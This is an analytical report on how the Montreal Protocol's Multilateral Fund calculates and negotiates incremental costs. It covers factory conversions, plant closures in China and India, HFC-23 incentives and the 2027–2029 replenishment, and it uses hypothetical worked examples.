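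The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) foresaw this in *Montreal Protocol Rejects HFCs as Substitutes for Ozone Depleting Substances*. It welcomed a round of projects that mostly avoided HFCs but criticised the committee for approving HFCs in several countries, including Argentina. It predicted that those conversions would require another phase-out and another twenty-year cycle of funding. It blamed the fund's limited money and the inadequate credit the fund gave for climate benefits. The parties had asked the committee to consider extra money for such benefits, in a decision that EIA quoted in a later briefing to the committee. The committee raised the HCFC thresholds by up to 25 per cent for low-warming technology in foam and commercial refrigeration.

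A donor asked to pay again can fairly object that it has already bought this factory one set of machines. The objection is strongest when the owner chose HFCs after 2016, knowing that the parties had agreed to phase them down. If the fund pays anyway, an owner has little reason to choose anything but the cheapest gas that meets the current rule.

The formula favours the owner, however. The baseline for a second conversion is a factory that goes on using HFCs on the line the fund helped to buy. The new calculation excludes the cost of leaving HCFCs, so the donors are paying for a further step that the parties added to the treaty later. The donors have lost the chance to cover both steps with one conversion, and the committee that approved the first project shares the blame for that.

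Decision 95/86 largely adopts the owner's view by funding a second conversion on the same terms as a first. Those terms also cover firms that moved to strongly warming HFCs after the Kigali Amendment's adoption under national plans the committee had already approved, and firms that made the move with their own money before 2025. Excluding the firms that used their own money would have punished them for not waiting for a grant. The 2025 deadline is a warning to anyone who chooses HFCs from now on.

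Where nothing better is available, the fund may pay a firm to replace one HFC with another that warms the climate less. The firm can apply again for funding to switch to a low-warming gas, but only if its country needs that switch to meet the last step of the phase-down.

Each country also has an overall limit, called its starting point, from which the committee subtracts funded reductions until no eligible amount is left. For HFCs, the committee measures this limit in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, so gases that cause more warming count for more per tonne. Suppose the plant's old gas warms the climate 2,000 times as much as carbon dioxide and an interim replacement 700 times as much. Its 100 tonnes then fall from 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to 70,000, although the plant still fills every unit with an HFC. According to UNEP, that remaining gas stays eligible if the country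 needs to eliminate it for the final step, even after the country has used up its starting point. The limit therefore does not apply in the case where a donor is most likely to complain of paying repeatedly.

Members could not agree in December 2024 on how high to set the starting point. They returned to the question in decision 96/50 of May 2025, and under the guidelines they are to consider the starting point's level at their last meeting of 2029.

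### Better machines and lower electricity bills

The $200,000 deduction for automation was easy to calculate because the supplier had quoted for it separately, but often the improvement is built into the machine. An owner who replaces a twenty-year-old filling line may find that every model on sale is faster and more accurate than the old one. A donor sees this as a windfall, because the owner gets a modern factory and would have had to pay for one sooner or later. The owner can reply that nobody sells the older kind any more, and that the fund is deducting a benefit the owner never asked for and now has to finance. The correct deduction depends on when the owner would have replaced the old line without the treaty.

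Energy efficiency raises this problem on a much larger scale. An air conditioner with a harmless coolant still harms the climate if it wastes electricity from a coal-fired power station. According to UNEP's record, a speaker at the parties' 2013 annual meeting was unsure whether the fund's criteria allowed it to pay for efficiency at all, and urged the parties to consider funding it. The Vienna draft then included a request to the committee for cost guidance on "maintaining and/or enhancing" efficiency when factories give up HFCs.

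The two verbs have different consequences for the formula. If a new gas makes an air conditioner less efficient, restoring its performance is part of the cost of switching, and it seems reasonable for the fund to pay. Enhancing efficiency makes the product better than the baseline, and much of the gain goes to the households that pay the electricity bills. Supporters of funding this answer that the world gains too, because power stations burn less fuel, and that a factory already rebuilding its product line can improve the design more cheaply than it could later.

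The committee dealt with efficiency funding outside the cost guidelines, so it doesn't compete with conversion costs under the threshold. TEAP lists a budget of $100 million for projects that maintain or improve efficiency in manufacturing. The committee also relaxed the cut-off date for these projects. A factory built before 1 January 2023 may qualify, case by case, if its owner has converted, or promised to convert, to lower-warming gases at its own expense. The country must show why it could not reach its stricter efficiency standards without funding for firms that missed the ordinary HFC cut-off date.

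The committee chose loans for the people and businesses that buy cooling equipment. It set aside $40 million for revolving funds, in which repayments from one borrower finance the next. National financial institutions must repay the money in full, and it returns to the Multilateral Fund after eight years. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) announces the first two projects, one of $21.9 million in Thailand and one of $22.3 million shared by Colombia, Ghana and Jordan.

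A loan fits this case because the borrower can repay it from its savings on electricity. By lending, the fund in effect deducts this domestic benefit, and so moves from gross towards net incremental cost.

### Whether a ceiling still honours "all"

Article 10 promises developing countries "all agreed incremental costs". Defenders of the thresholds can answer that the committee has not agreed to costs above them, so the fund breaks no promise by leaving those costs unpaid. That is a sound reading of the text, but it makes the promise depend on the committee's generosity. A committee that agreed to half of every bill could also say it had met all agreed costs. The Vienna draft is harder to narrow in this way because it had rich countries providing "sufficient additional financial resources" to offset the costs of the HFC limits.

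Under the HFC rates for domestic refrigeration, the refrigerator factory from the first example would have a ceiling of $275,200 for its 20,000 kilograms of coolant, or $13.76 per kilogram. That is less than a third of its $850,000 incremental cost. The factory could not claim the small-firm supplement, because it uses more than 15 tonnes and makes 100,000 units a year. The example's costs were invented, so they don't prove that $13.76 is too low, but they do show how a limit per kilogram can burden manufacturers whose products each hold little coolant. A refrigerator holds only 200 grams, but its maker must still buy detectors, redesign the cabinet and retrain the staff.

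Thresholds also affect the choice of technology. The guidelines let each country choose its own alternatives, but the threshold for a sector is the same whichever it chooses. If one safe technology costs an air-conditioner maker $12 per kilogram and a better one costs $16, the country may choose the better one, but the owner has to pay the $2.40 per kilogram above the threshold. Some negotiators evidently expected this to cause trouble. A companion text from Vienna, UNEP's *Solutions on challenges regarding funding issues and flexibility in implementation*, would have required the committee's chair to tell the parties whenever its deliberations had changed a country's strategy or choice of technology.

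The donors' best argument for a threshold is that it limits the damage from inflated claims without any investigation. A small secretariat cannot investigate the hidden costs that Kerr analysed at every factory in more than a hundred countries. A threshold also steers a fixed budget towards conversions that are cheap per kilogram, so the fund removes more gas. The drawback is that factories that are expensive to convert do so late or at their owners' expense.

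A threshold could also cause the opposite problem by encouraging every owner to ask for the maximum. TEAP's figures on the cost per kilogram of HCFC conversions supported by the fund suggest that this was not common in most sectors, where projects did not cluster at the limit.

| Dollars per kilogram, HCFC projects | Threshold | Average outside China | Range outside China | Average in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
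| Polyurethane foam | 7.83 | 7.37 | 5.12–9.89 | 4.96 |
| Extruded polystyrene foam | 8.22 | 5.74 | 2.14–13.24 | 4.70 |
| Commercial refrigeration | 15.21 | 10.96 | 4.80–16.19 | 9.15 |
| Room air conditioners | Case by case | 10.05 | 6.14–15.71 | 4.74 |

Outside China, projects in commercial refrigeration and polystyrene foam averaged about 70 per cent of the threshold, so committee members and the fund's staff were examining costs as well as checking them against a limit. In polyurethane foam, the average across more than 900 firms in 46 countries was 94 per cent, which could mean that owners aimed for the threshold or that the committee had estimated the true cost well. The most expensive projects in all three sectors exceeded the threshold. The supplement for low-warming technology and the 40 per cent supplement for small foam makers could explain the excess in polyurethane foam, but in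 polystyrene foam neither supplement alone would raise the threshold to $13.24.

Converting room air-conditioner plants in China cost less than half as much per kilogram as elsewhere. TEAP treated the two groups separately because their markets and the structure and size of their firms differ so much. A uniform threshold high enough for a small manufacturer in a small country is far above what a huge Chinese plant needs. The committee avoids some of this overpayment by negotiating China's plans individually, and it approved the second stage of China's HCFC plan at a lower level than the first.

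These averages can't show whether owners recovered their full costs. They come from the fund's own project documents, so they exclude costs that the committee refused to count. They also mix technologies. Some air-conditioner projects adopted HFCs and others propane, which is flammable and needs more safety equipment. TEAP warns that its source often merged subsectors and did not represent all countries.

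Even so, because thresholds differed from historical costs, the parties told TEAP to use both when estimating the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029. That choice alone changed the estimate for the last HCFC conversions in 15 countries by about $135 million.

The Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), a group of 19 mostly donor countries, assessed the fund by reviewing documents, interviewing staff and surveying partners in 26 countries. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) calls the fund "very cost-conscious" and says it had achieved, or was on course to achieve, the vast majority of its targets. This is good evidence that thresholds did not stop countries from complying, but weaker evidence that the fund paid all their incremental costs, because a country can also meet its target by making its factory owners pay part of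 the bill. MOPAN also found that the fund's own evaluations tended to present findings without explaining them. The foam figures need explaining, because an average close to the threshold is consistent with both accurate pricing and inflated claims.

TEAP found too little experience from approved HFC plans to calculate historical costs, and it did not use the HCFC averages because the HFC thresholds are higher. The threshold for polyurethane foam rose from $7.83 to $9.00 per kilogram, and the one for commercial refrigeration from $15.21 to $16.50. Room air conditioners, which had no threshold under the HCFC guidelines, now have one about a third above the HCFC average outside China. The thresholds cover only the first stage of each country's HFC plan, and TEAP expects the committee to review them in 2028.

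## Closing chemical plants: lost profits, idle capacity and an unwanted by-product

When a chemical plant closes, most of the owner's loss is future profit. The Indicative List allows claims for plants that shut early or stand idle but does not mention profit, so the Executive Committee had to decide how much to pay for a closure.

The Multilateral Fund was late to consider paying CFC producers to close. *World Bank Team On Cfc Phaseout* (Business Standard, December 1998) reported that grants for CFCs had so far gone only to firms that used the gases. The plants that made CFCs could therefore keep selling to anyone who had not yet converted. Producers are few and large, so closing one affects many buyers at once. *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly, 2004), an evaluation of the World Bank's part in the fund, found that phase-out had been relatively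 efficient where there were few producers and governments enforced their rules. It cites an official in Mongolia who expected no more CFC-12 from Russia because production there had stopped in 2000.

### Pricing a closure

A hypothetical plant makes 5,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and sells them for $2.00 a kilogram. Raw materials, energy, wages and upkeep cost $1.40 a kilogram, so the owner earns $0.60 a kilogram, or $3 million a year. The machinery would last another ten years.

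Ten years of profit add up to $30 million, but a fund that pays today should pay less than that, because the owner can invest the money in the meantime. Economists correct for this by calculating a present value. They divide each year's profit by one plus the interest rate, once for every year of waiting. At 10 per cent, the first year's $3 million is worth $2.73 million today and the tenth year's is worth $1.16 million. For all ten years, in millions of dollars:

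present value = 3/1.1 + 3/1.1² + … + 3/1.1¹⁰ = 18.4

The owner also has to pay off the workers and take the plant apart, and can sell the land and scrap.

| Millions of dollars | |
|---|---|
| Lost profit | 18.4 |
| Severance pay, 200 workers at $5,000 | 1.0 |
| Dismantling and clean-up | 1.5 |
| Sale of land and scrap | −0.9 |
| Total | 20.0 |

That is $4 for each kilogram of annual output. Over nine-tenths of it is lost profit, which depends on forecasts. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

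| Assumption changed | Lost profit, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4 |
| The plant would have lasted five years, not ten | 11.4 |
| The discount rate is 5 per cent, not 10 | 23.2 |
| Sales would have shrunk each year by a tenth of today's level | 11.6 |
| The plant closes in ten equal yearly steps, not all at once | 8.7 |

Shrinking sales are the hardest assumption to settle, because the fund is also paying the plant's customers to switch to other gases. The owner can argue that those customers are leaving because of the treaty, and that the fund exists to pay the treaty's costs. This is a better argument than the donor's, which is that the plant was going to lose them anyway. If the baseline already includes everyone else's compliance, a producer left with no customers is treated as losing nothing by closing and receives no compensation. A fund can fairly leave out sales that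 the plant would have lost without any treaty.

Kelly notes that the fund's method assumes that phasing out a gas is cost-neutral for the firm. For a closure, this can hold only if the fund covers lost profit, because paying only for severance and demolition would leave the owner far worse off. But the owner knows the plant's margins better than any auditor, and even an auditor who sees the past accounts must guess at the next ten years. The hidden costs that Kerr analysed are therefore a bigger problem for closures than for a filling machine, which a supplier can price.

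### Bargaining over CFCs

A subgroup of the Executive Committee met four times in the year to November 1998 to work on guidelines for compensating closed plants, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Tenth Meeting of the Parties* (1998). Its members included China and India, whose producers stood to receive the money, and donors such as the United States. The committee could draw on an agreement from November 1997, in which it promised China $62 million to end the production and use of halons, gases used in fire extinguishers. It released the money in yearly instalments, provided China kept to the agreed schedule.

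The two large CFC agreements followed in 1999. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Eleventh Meeting of the Parties* (1999) records that in March the committee approved $150 million over ten years for China to reduce and then close its entire CFC production. In November it approved $82 million for India, also over ten years. Together, the two sums equalled about a year and a half of donors' pledges. India's closure funding was also larger than everything else the fund was spending there. A government answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, put the committee's approvals for conversion projects in India at $47 million over three years.

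India's negotiations are better documented. According to Business Standard, a nine-member World Bank team was due to spend the second week of December 1998 visiting the country's four main CFC makers to appraise their costs, after a smaller team had collected data on the industry. Industrialised countries wanted to give producers cheap loans, while India and other developing countries insisted on grants because they feared that even an interest-free loan would add to their debts.

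Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) gives the figures on the table during four years of argument.

| Millions of dollars | |
|---|---|
| India's request | 250 |
| World Bank's estimate | 179 |
| India's reduced demand | 101 |
| The most donors would offer | 59 |
| Settlement | 82 |

The midpoint between the last two positions is $80 million, so the settlement looks much more like splitting the difference than a present-value calculation. The settlement was 46 per cent of the World Bank's estimate, so if the Bank was right, India's producers received less than half their incremental cost. But the estimate may have been too high, or may have included items that donors refused to count. The magazine places the final round in Beijing in late November, but UNEP dates the agreement to 1 October, so the magazine's account of who changed position and when may be slightly wrong.

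The headline figure also overstates the value of what India received, because most of the money came later. Down To Earth reports payments of $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. If India received the $22 million in two equal parts, the payments were worth about $58 million in 1999 at a discount rate of 10 per cent.

The committee's report to the parties gives the totals and the number of years for both countries, but no profit margin, plant life or discount rate. The parties didn't need to agree on these to agree on a lump sum. India could believe that its producers were losing $101 million, a donor could believe that they were losing $59 million, and both could still accept $82 million. Each side could use the subtraction to argue for its own figure, but they set the amount by bargaining.

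Settling this way lets the fund know its whole liability in advance. Afterwards, it only has to check how much gas the plants make, which is easier than auditing their profits. The producers carry the risk that closing costs more than expected and keep the difference if it costs less. But the next claimant has a price to refer to and no method for calculating one, and outsiders can't tell whether the payment covered the loss or exceeded it.

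A lump sum can also obscure questions that the rules were meant to settle. Under the Indicative List, a producer can claim for an idle plant only if no new or converted capacity replaces it. Down To Earth reported that the four Indian companies were expected to spend the money on developing alternatives to CFCs. If that meant building plants to make the alternatives, the companies would, on a strict reading, have had to choose between compensation for the old plants and help with the new ones.

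The magazine's analysts thought India had done well, since China received only $150 million for closing 50,000 tonnes of annual production and India received $82 million for 23,000. China received $3.00 for each kilogram of annual production and India $3.57. With Kelly's figure of 45,000 tonnes for China, the gap shrinks to less than 10 per cent. India's agreement also covered closing "eventually HCFC production capacity", in addition to CFC production.

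The agreements left each government to deal with its own firms. India compensated producers for staying under yearly production ceilings, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. World Bank (2014) describes yearly bidding in China under a programme that came to include CFC production. Firms proposed an amount to phase out and itemised the cost, and those asking for the least money per kilogram won contracts. Bidding helps when firms' true costs are hidden, because a firm that exaggerates may lose the contract to a rival. It would probably have worked less well in India, which had only four producers. Even with many bidders, an owner has some reason to hold out, because the plants that stay open can charge more as the others close.

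The agreements succeeded in cutting output. The World Bank reported in 2013 that China had closed its CFC and halon capacity nearly three years ahead of schedule. According to UNEP, by 2008 the committee also had a working group on accelerating India's closure. The parties then found that they still needed a small amount of pharmaceutical-grade CFCs for some asthma inhalers, so in 2009 they asked the committee to consider changing both agreements to let China and India produce these CFCs. UNEP reports that the committee made the changes the following spring.

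### Idle lines, and lines that can make something else

HCFCs, the next family of gases, raised harder questions about what counted as a plant's loss. In 2007 the parties brought forward the end of HCFC production and use, and promised to cover the incremental cost for both producers and users. UNEP's account of the preparations shows a more orderly approach than in the 1990s. The committee told countries ready to stop production to submit a strategy and preliminary data on each plant, and to request an audit. It adopted terms of reference for the audits in April 2010, but that July its members had still not agreed on guidelines for what to pay.

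The main negotiation was with China, which made 92 per cent of the developing world's HCFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China Agrees to Massive Climate Mitigation* called the talks extended and controversial. They ended in April 2013, when the fund promised China up to $385 million to close all production for controlled uses by 2030. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) puts the maximum at $380 million. The first $95 million was to cover four years, in which China would freeze its output and then cut it by 10 per cent, or 47,000 tonnes. The fund would verify each step before paying for the next, and would deduct any interest China earned on the money.

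If 47,000 tonnes was a tenth of China's output, the whole was about 470,000 tonnes, and the three closure agreements compare as follows.

| | Maximum payment, millions of dollars | Annual output, tonnes | Dollars per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, CFCs | 150 | 45,000 | 3.33 |
| India, CFCs | 82 | 22,588 | 3.63 |
| China, HCFCs | 385 | About 470,000 | 0.82 |

The formula plausibly explains the lower HCFC price. The producers had seventeen years' notice, so many could go on earning until their plants wore out. They may also have had thinner margins, but the announcements of the deal, like the CFC reports, give no profit figures. The payments were weighted towards the start, with a quarter of the money for the first tenth of the output. This suits producers but leaves the fund with less to withhold later. China closed more than the minimum. The World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction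 in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014) reported that the lines due to close by 2015 accounted for nearly 16 per cent of the production China had agreed to end.

China also had idle production lines. An idle line earns nothing, so on a strict calculation its owner loses nothing by scrapping it. Suppose the invented CFC plant could make 8,000 tonnes a year but sells only 5,000. A claim based on capacity would put the lost profit at $29.5 million, but the real figure is $18.4 million. Paying for capacity would also reward anyone who had built too much of it. The committee sets cut-off dates partly to prevent this.

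The fund nevertheless has a good reason to want idle lines gone. If it closes a busy plant and leaves an idle one nearby, the idle plant can take over the orders. The owner of the idle line can also point out that demand might have recovered, and that the chance of restarting had some value, though much less than a running plant. The agreement with China also required it to retire its unused capacity. UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030* reports that the $385 million paid for both ending production and retiring this surplus, and gives no separate price for the surplus.

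Some CFC lines were in swing plants, which could switch to making HCFC-22, the most common HCFC. If the hypothetical plant could earn $0.40 a kilogram on HCFC-22 and sell the same quantity, stopping CFCs would cost its owner only $0.20 a kilogram, and the lost profit would fall from $18.4 million to $6.1 million. Paying the full amount would then be too much, but a fund that pays the smaller amount may face a second claim when the parties phase out HCFC-22 too. India's agreement dealt with this by covering both gases in one payment.

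The Protocol allows plants to keep making HCFCs indefinitely for use as feedstock, a raw material that is used up in making another chemical. Most feedstock HCFC-22 goes into fluoropolymers such as the coating on non-stick pans. A plant that takes the fund's money and then sells the same gas to a plastics maker has lost few of its sales. Under the 2013 agreement, plants that received funding could not switch to making feedstock, and China was to dismantle the lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses.

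This condition goes further than the treaty does. An owner who could legally have switched to making feedstock gives up that business under the agreement with the fund, and could reasonably ask for the loss to be included in the price. The fund could have paid less and let the plant switch, but it would then have had to trace where each tonne went for as long as the plant stood. Dismantling the line makes tracing unnecessary. The agreement also left out plants already making feedstock, as the Environmental Investigation Agency pointed out, and these can expand as demand for plastics grows. China has since announced stricter environmental assessments for new feedstock projects, according to ChemRadar, a service that follows chemical regulation.

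Closing production lines on schedule has not made HCFCs scarce. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) calculated that between 2014 and 2024 developing countries produced 19,976 tonnes (weighted by damage to the ozone layer) more than they reported consuming, enough for 1.7 years of consumption at the level permitted in 2025. The total doesn't show where the gas went, and some of it may have been lawfully exported to developed countries. But if much of it is in storage or in unrecorded trade, the fund has paid to reduce output while a stock of gas built up that the reported figures don't show.

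### What an HFC producer can claim

For HFCs, the committee has written down what it earlier settled by bargaining. The guidelines that UNEP reported to the parties in 2025 make these costs payable to a producer:

- profit lost because a plant closes or reduces its output
- compensation for displaced workers
- dismantling
- technical assistance, and research aimed at making low-warming alternatives cheaper
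- patents, designs and extra royalties
- conversion to making low-warming alternatives, where this is feasible and cost-effective
- reducing emissions of the by-product HFC-23

Negotiators had dropped lost jobs from the drafts by 1990, but the guidelines list them as a compensable item for chemical workers, though not for employees of a refrigerator maker that shuts. The guidelines set binding dollar-per-kilogram rates for factories but none for chemical producers, so the profit margin, plant life and discount rate remain open to negotiation. The committee put off deciding on compensation for "compliance-related control obligations", which it will consider case by case once countries have officially reported how much HFC they make.

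The phrase about reduced output matters more for HFCs than it did for CFCs, because the Kigali Amendment only phases HFCs down, so a plant may run for decades at a lower rate. Suppose the invented plant made HFCs at the same margin and had to cut its output by a tenth, from 5,000 tonnes to 4,500. At $0.60 a kilogram, its profit would fall by $300,000 a year. But every other producer would be cutting output too, and gas usually costs more when it is scarcer. A price rise of 6.7 cents a kilogram, or just over 3 per cent, would restore the plant's profit to $3 million. A larger rise would make its profit higher than it was before the treaty.

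A fund that reimburses lost profit should therefore subtract the gain from higher prices. The owner will object that nobody can forecast those prices, and that customers may switch to other gases if HFCs become too expensive. One fair solution is to pay afterwards, based on the prices producers actually received. That would protect the fund from overpaying, but it would also give up the fixed sum that made it possible to sign the 1999 and 2013 agreements.

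### HFC-23: the same gas under two payment rules

Any plant that makes HCFC-22 also makes a little HFC-23, which has few uses. For years many plants vented it. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate 14,800 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Incinerating it is cheap relative to the warming this prevents. International schemes have paid for incineration first through carbon credits and then by reimbursing the cost, so HFC-23 is an unusually clear test of how the payment rule affects behaviour.

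Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and 300 tonnes of HFC-23 along with it. An incinerator costs $5 million to install and $1 million a year to run. Over ten years, at the same 10 per cent discount rate, the incremental cost of destroying the gas is about $11 million.

Under the Clean Development Mechanism, the owner could sell a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided. Those 300 tonnes are equivalent to 4.44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. At an invented price of $10 a credit, buyers would pay the owner $44.4 million a year. Over ten years, that is about $273 million in present value, nearly 25 times the cost of the work.

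Overpayment on this scale changes how the owner runs the plant. Each tonne of HCFC-22 comes with 30 kilograms of HFC-23, worth $4,440 in credits. If the tonne costs $1,200 to make, the owner can give the refrigerant away and still make a profit. Running the process less carefully, so that it yields 40 kilograms of HFC-23 per tonne, raises the credits to $5,920. The mechanism's rules limited credits based on a plant's past output, but owners still had a reason to produce up to the limit.

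Producers largely followed the financial incentive. Inside Climate News (2021) reported that plants, the vast majority in China, made excess HCFC-22 as inefficiently as possible in order to destroy more of the by-product. One interviewee said that the companies had made billions of dollars in windfall profit and that generating HFC-23 had become their main business. In Nature in 2007, Michael Wara, a lawyer who studies carbon markets, estimated that credits from HFC-23 projects would total about €4.7 billion by 2012, while simply paying the plants to capture and destroy the gas would cost about €100 million. The European Union, the largest buyer, stopped accepting the credits in its carbon market in 2013.

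The credits also worked against the Montreal Protocol by subsidising production of HCFC-22, an ozone-depleting gas, while the Executive Committee was preparing to pay owners to close the plants that made it. An owner who included credit income in a plant's expected profit could have demanded a very large sum for closing it. The committee would have had good grounds to refuse, since the income came from another treaty's pricing mistake, but a formula based on lost profit does not automatically exclude that income.

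In its HCFC agreement with the committee, China promised only "best efforts" to manage by-products. The Environmental Investigation Agency wanted a binding duty to destroy HFC-23 at every plant, including the feedstock plants outside the agreement. It cited studies that traced the gas's rising atmospheric concentration mainly to venting in China. In the next phase of funding, the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) went further and included cutting greenhouse gas emissions from the production sector among the project's objectives.

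The Kigali Amendment made destroying HFC-23 an obligation, and the current guidelines treat the cost as payable. A producer can claim for making less of the gas, destroying it, or turning it into other chemicals. Here too, the size of the claim depends on the baseline. A plant that has always vented the gas needs money to buy and run an incinerator, while one that already bought an incinerator with carbon credits needs only the running costs, about $6 million of the $11 million in the example.

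In October 2016, the month the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, India's government ordered the country's HCFC-22 producers to destroy HFC-23 at their own expense. The order is easy to justify, because destruction costs little compared with the value of the refrigerant, and the firm that creates the waste pays to get rid of it. But once such an order is in force, a strict assessor could say that the producers would destroy the gas anyway, so their incremental cost is zero. A government that waited for the fund would have kept its claim. The GEF's council had worried about this penalty on early action in 1995, and here it would fall on an order that cut emissions at no cost to donors.

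Neither payment nor regulation cuts emissions if factories don't run their incinerators. Kieran Stanley and colleagues, writing in Nature Communications in 2020, calculated that the measures China and India had announced should have cut global emissions of HFC-23 by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017. Their atmospheric measurements showed that emissions instead rose, to a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018. They thought it likely that the reported reductions had not fully happened, or that factories were making HCFC-22 without reporting it. China's current plan bans producers from releasing by-products directly without a quota, according to ChemRadar.

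The measurements can't identify which plants were responsible, or whether those plants had received money for destruction, but they do point to a weakness of paying only incremental cost. Carbon credits paid far more than destruction cost, but owners earned them only by burning the gas and documenting it, so they lost money whenever the incinerator was off. An owner reimbursed by a fund in advance saves money by switching it off. Paying only incremental cost therefore requires much closer monitoring than the credits did, ideally with continuous measurements at the plant and independent readings of the air downwind.

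## Sizing the fund for 2027 to 2029: allowed use or actual use as the baseline

Every three years the parties decide how much money the Multilateral Fund will have in total, before most of the claims on it exist. TEAP first estimates the need, and the parties then negotiate a sum, called a replenishment. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), published in May, estimated the need for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion. In November the parties settled on $695 million. Much of the argument in between concerned whether to measure a country's reductions from the amount of gas the treaty allows it to use or from the amount it actually uses.

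### From tonnes to dollars

The estimate covers 144 developing countries and two families of gases, HCFCs and HFCs. Countries must phase out almost all HCFCs by 2030. For HFCs, most countries must cut their use to 10 per cent below their treaty baseline by 2029 and 30 per cent below it by 2035. The ten countries on the later timetable must freeze their use in 2028 and cut it by 10 per cent by 2032.

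For each country, TEAP works out how many tonnes the country must cut to meet the next targets and subtracts the tonnes the fund has already agreed to pay for. It divides the rest among sectors according to how the country uses the gas and multiplies each sector's tonnes by a rate per kilogram. Finally, it deducts 15 per cent for foreign ownership and adds the agencies' fees.

The thresholds described earlier apply to factories. For servicing, the repair and refilling of equipment already in use, TEAP applies $5.10 per kilogram of HFC. Servicing has no production line to convert, so the money pays for things such as training technicians and recovering old gas. According to TEAP's presentation to the parties in July, servicing accounts for about a fifth of HFC use in the largest consuming country but 93 per cent in the smallest consumers. The servicing rate therefore matters more to most countries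 than any factory threshold.

TEAP took the 15 per cent deduction from earlier replenishment reports. It asked the fund's secretariat for a better figure, but there was too little data to produce one, and the secretariat thought 15 per cent reasonable. In the estimates for 15 countries that still have HCFC factories to convert, the deduction removes about $25 million from the low estimate and $47 million from the high one, before agency fees. TEAP conceded that the deduction is wrong for small firms on the higher HFC rates, because firms must be wholly locally owned to qualify for those rates. It had also left out the cost of the units that manage national projects. Correcting both could raise the total by around 15 per cent.

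The two ends of the range differ by $473 million, and most of that has nothing to do with what a conversion costs.

| Millions of dollars | |
|---|---|
| Low end | 1,282 |
| Paying for later HFC cuts sooner | +268 |
| HCFC factories at the committee's thresholds, not at past costs | +122 |
| Other items, mainly energy efficiency | +61 |
| Higher HFC rates for small firms | +23 |
| High end (steps rounded) | 1,755 |

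The $268 million is a difference in timing, because the nine-year HFC bill is about $2.2 billion at both the high and low ends. By the end of 2025, the committee had approved first-stage HFC plans for 83 countries on the earlier timetable, and 70 of them will need a second stage to reach the 2035 target. At the high end, the fund pays 60 per cent of their second-stage money in 2027 to 2029, while at the low end it pays none of it until 2030.

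### A thousand tonnes on paper

For most countries, the treaty baseline for HFCs is their average HFC use in 2020 to 2022 plus 65 per cent of their HCFC baseline, which dates from 2009 and 2010. The HCFC component allows for users who are still moving from HCFCs to HFCs. But countries had to cut their HCFC use by 67.5 per cent by 2025, and wherever users replaced HCFCs with something other than an HFC, the allowance made for them goes unused.

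A hypothetical country used 480 tonnes of HFCs a year from 2020 to 2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 800 tonnes. If we ignore differences in how much each gas warms the climate, its treaty baseline is 480 plus 65% of 800, or 1,000 tonnes. Its use has since grown to 600 tonnes, and its limit for 2029 is 900.

The country can expect $510,000 if its required cut is measured from the treaty baseline (100 tonnes at $5.10 per kilogram), but nothing if the cut is measured from actual use, which is already 300 tonnes below its limit.

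Neither method uses the formula's own baseline, which depends on how fast use would grow without the fund's money. The last column below assumes growth of 5 per cent a year from 600 tonnes in 2026.

| Cumulative cut and cost | From the treaty baseline | From latest use | From forecast use |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2029 (limit 900 tonnes) | 100 tonnes, $510,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| By 2035 (limit 700 tonnes) | 300 tonnes, $1.53 million | Nothing | 231 tonnes, $1.18 million |

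If this forecast is correct, the donors are right about 2029 and the country is mostly right about 2035. If the fund waits until use exceeds the limit, it will have to pay to replace equipment that the country could have avoided buying. India made this complaint in 1994, and forecasts are no easier to check now than they were then.

The treaty baseline also avoids penalising countries that switched early to other coolants, but it can make the fund pay for reductions in gas that nobody was using or was going to use.

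Some countries instead use more HFCs than their treaty baselines. EIA (2025) lists 14 countries with worrying HFC use. In their most recent reports, 11 of them were at least 25 per cent above their baselines, including two whose use was more than double the baseline. The pandemic may have contributed, because low sales in 2020 to 2022 would have produced a low baseline. The parties took a decision on that problem for certain countries in 2023.

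These countries would receive more money if the baseline were actual use. If the invented country used 1,250 tonnes, it would need to cut 350 tonnes to reach its 2029 limit, and its claim would rise from $510,000 to $1.785 million. Donors who favour actual use would then have to decide whether to pay to cut consumption above the legal limit. Paying would reward overuse, but otherwise the countries furthest from compliance would get the least help per tonne.

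### The argument in Bangkok

The parties discussed the estimate in Bangkok in July 2026. They had asked TEAP for a "compliance-based methodology" without specifying which baseline to use. Members of TEAP's task force said they took this to mean the treaty baseline, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) identifies speakers whom the official report leaves unnamed. It reports that Canada, Japan, the European Union and the United States wanted TEAP to use actual consumption, past project costs and the share of earlier budgets that the fund had spent. The United States complained that TEAP was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist". Japan questioned the assumption that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment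 would ratify it in time to claim funding, and TEAP admitted that the assumption was optimistic.

TEAP's own report gave the donors another argument. It found that China and India were producing HFCs well below their coming limits, concluded that neither would need money to cut production before 2030, and allowed $2 million for preparing plans. For consumption, it measured from the treaty baseline no matter how little a country was using. The difference is partly defensible, because a country below its limit doesn't need to close plants but may still need to train technicians. But multiplying a rate by unused tonnes is a strange way to estimate the cost of that training.

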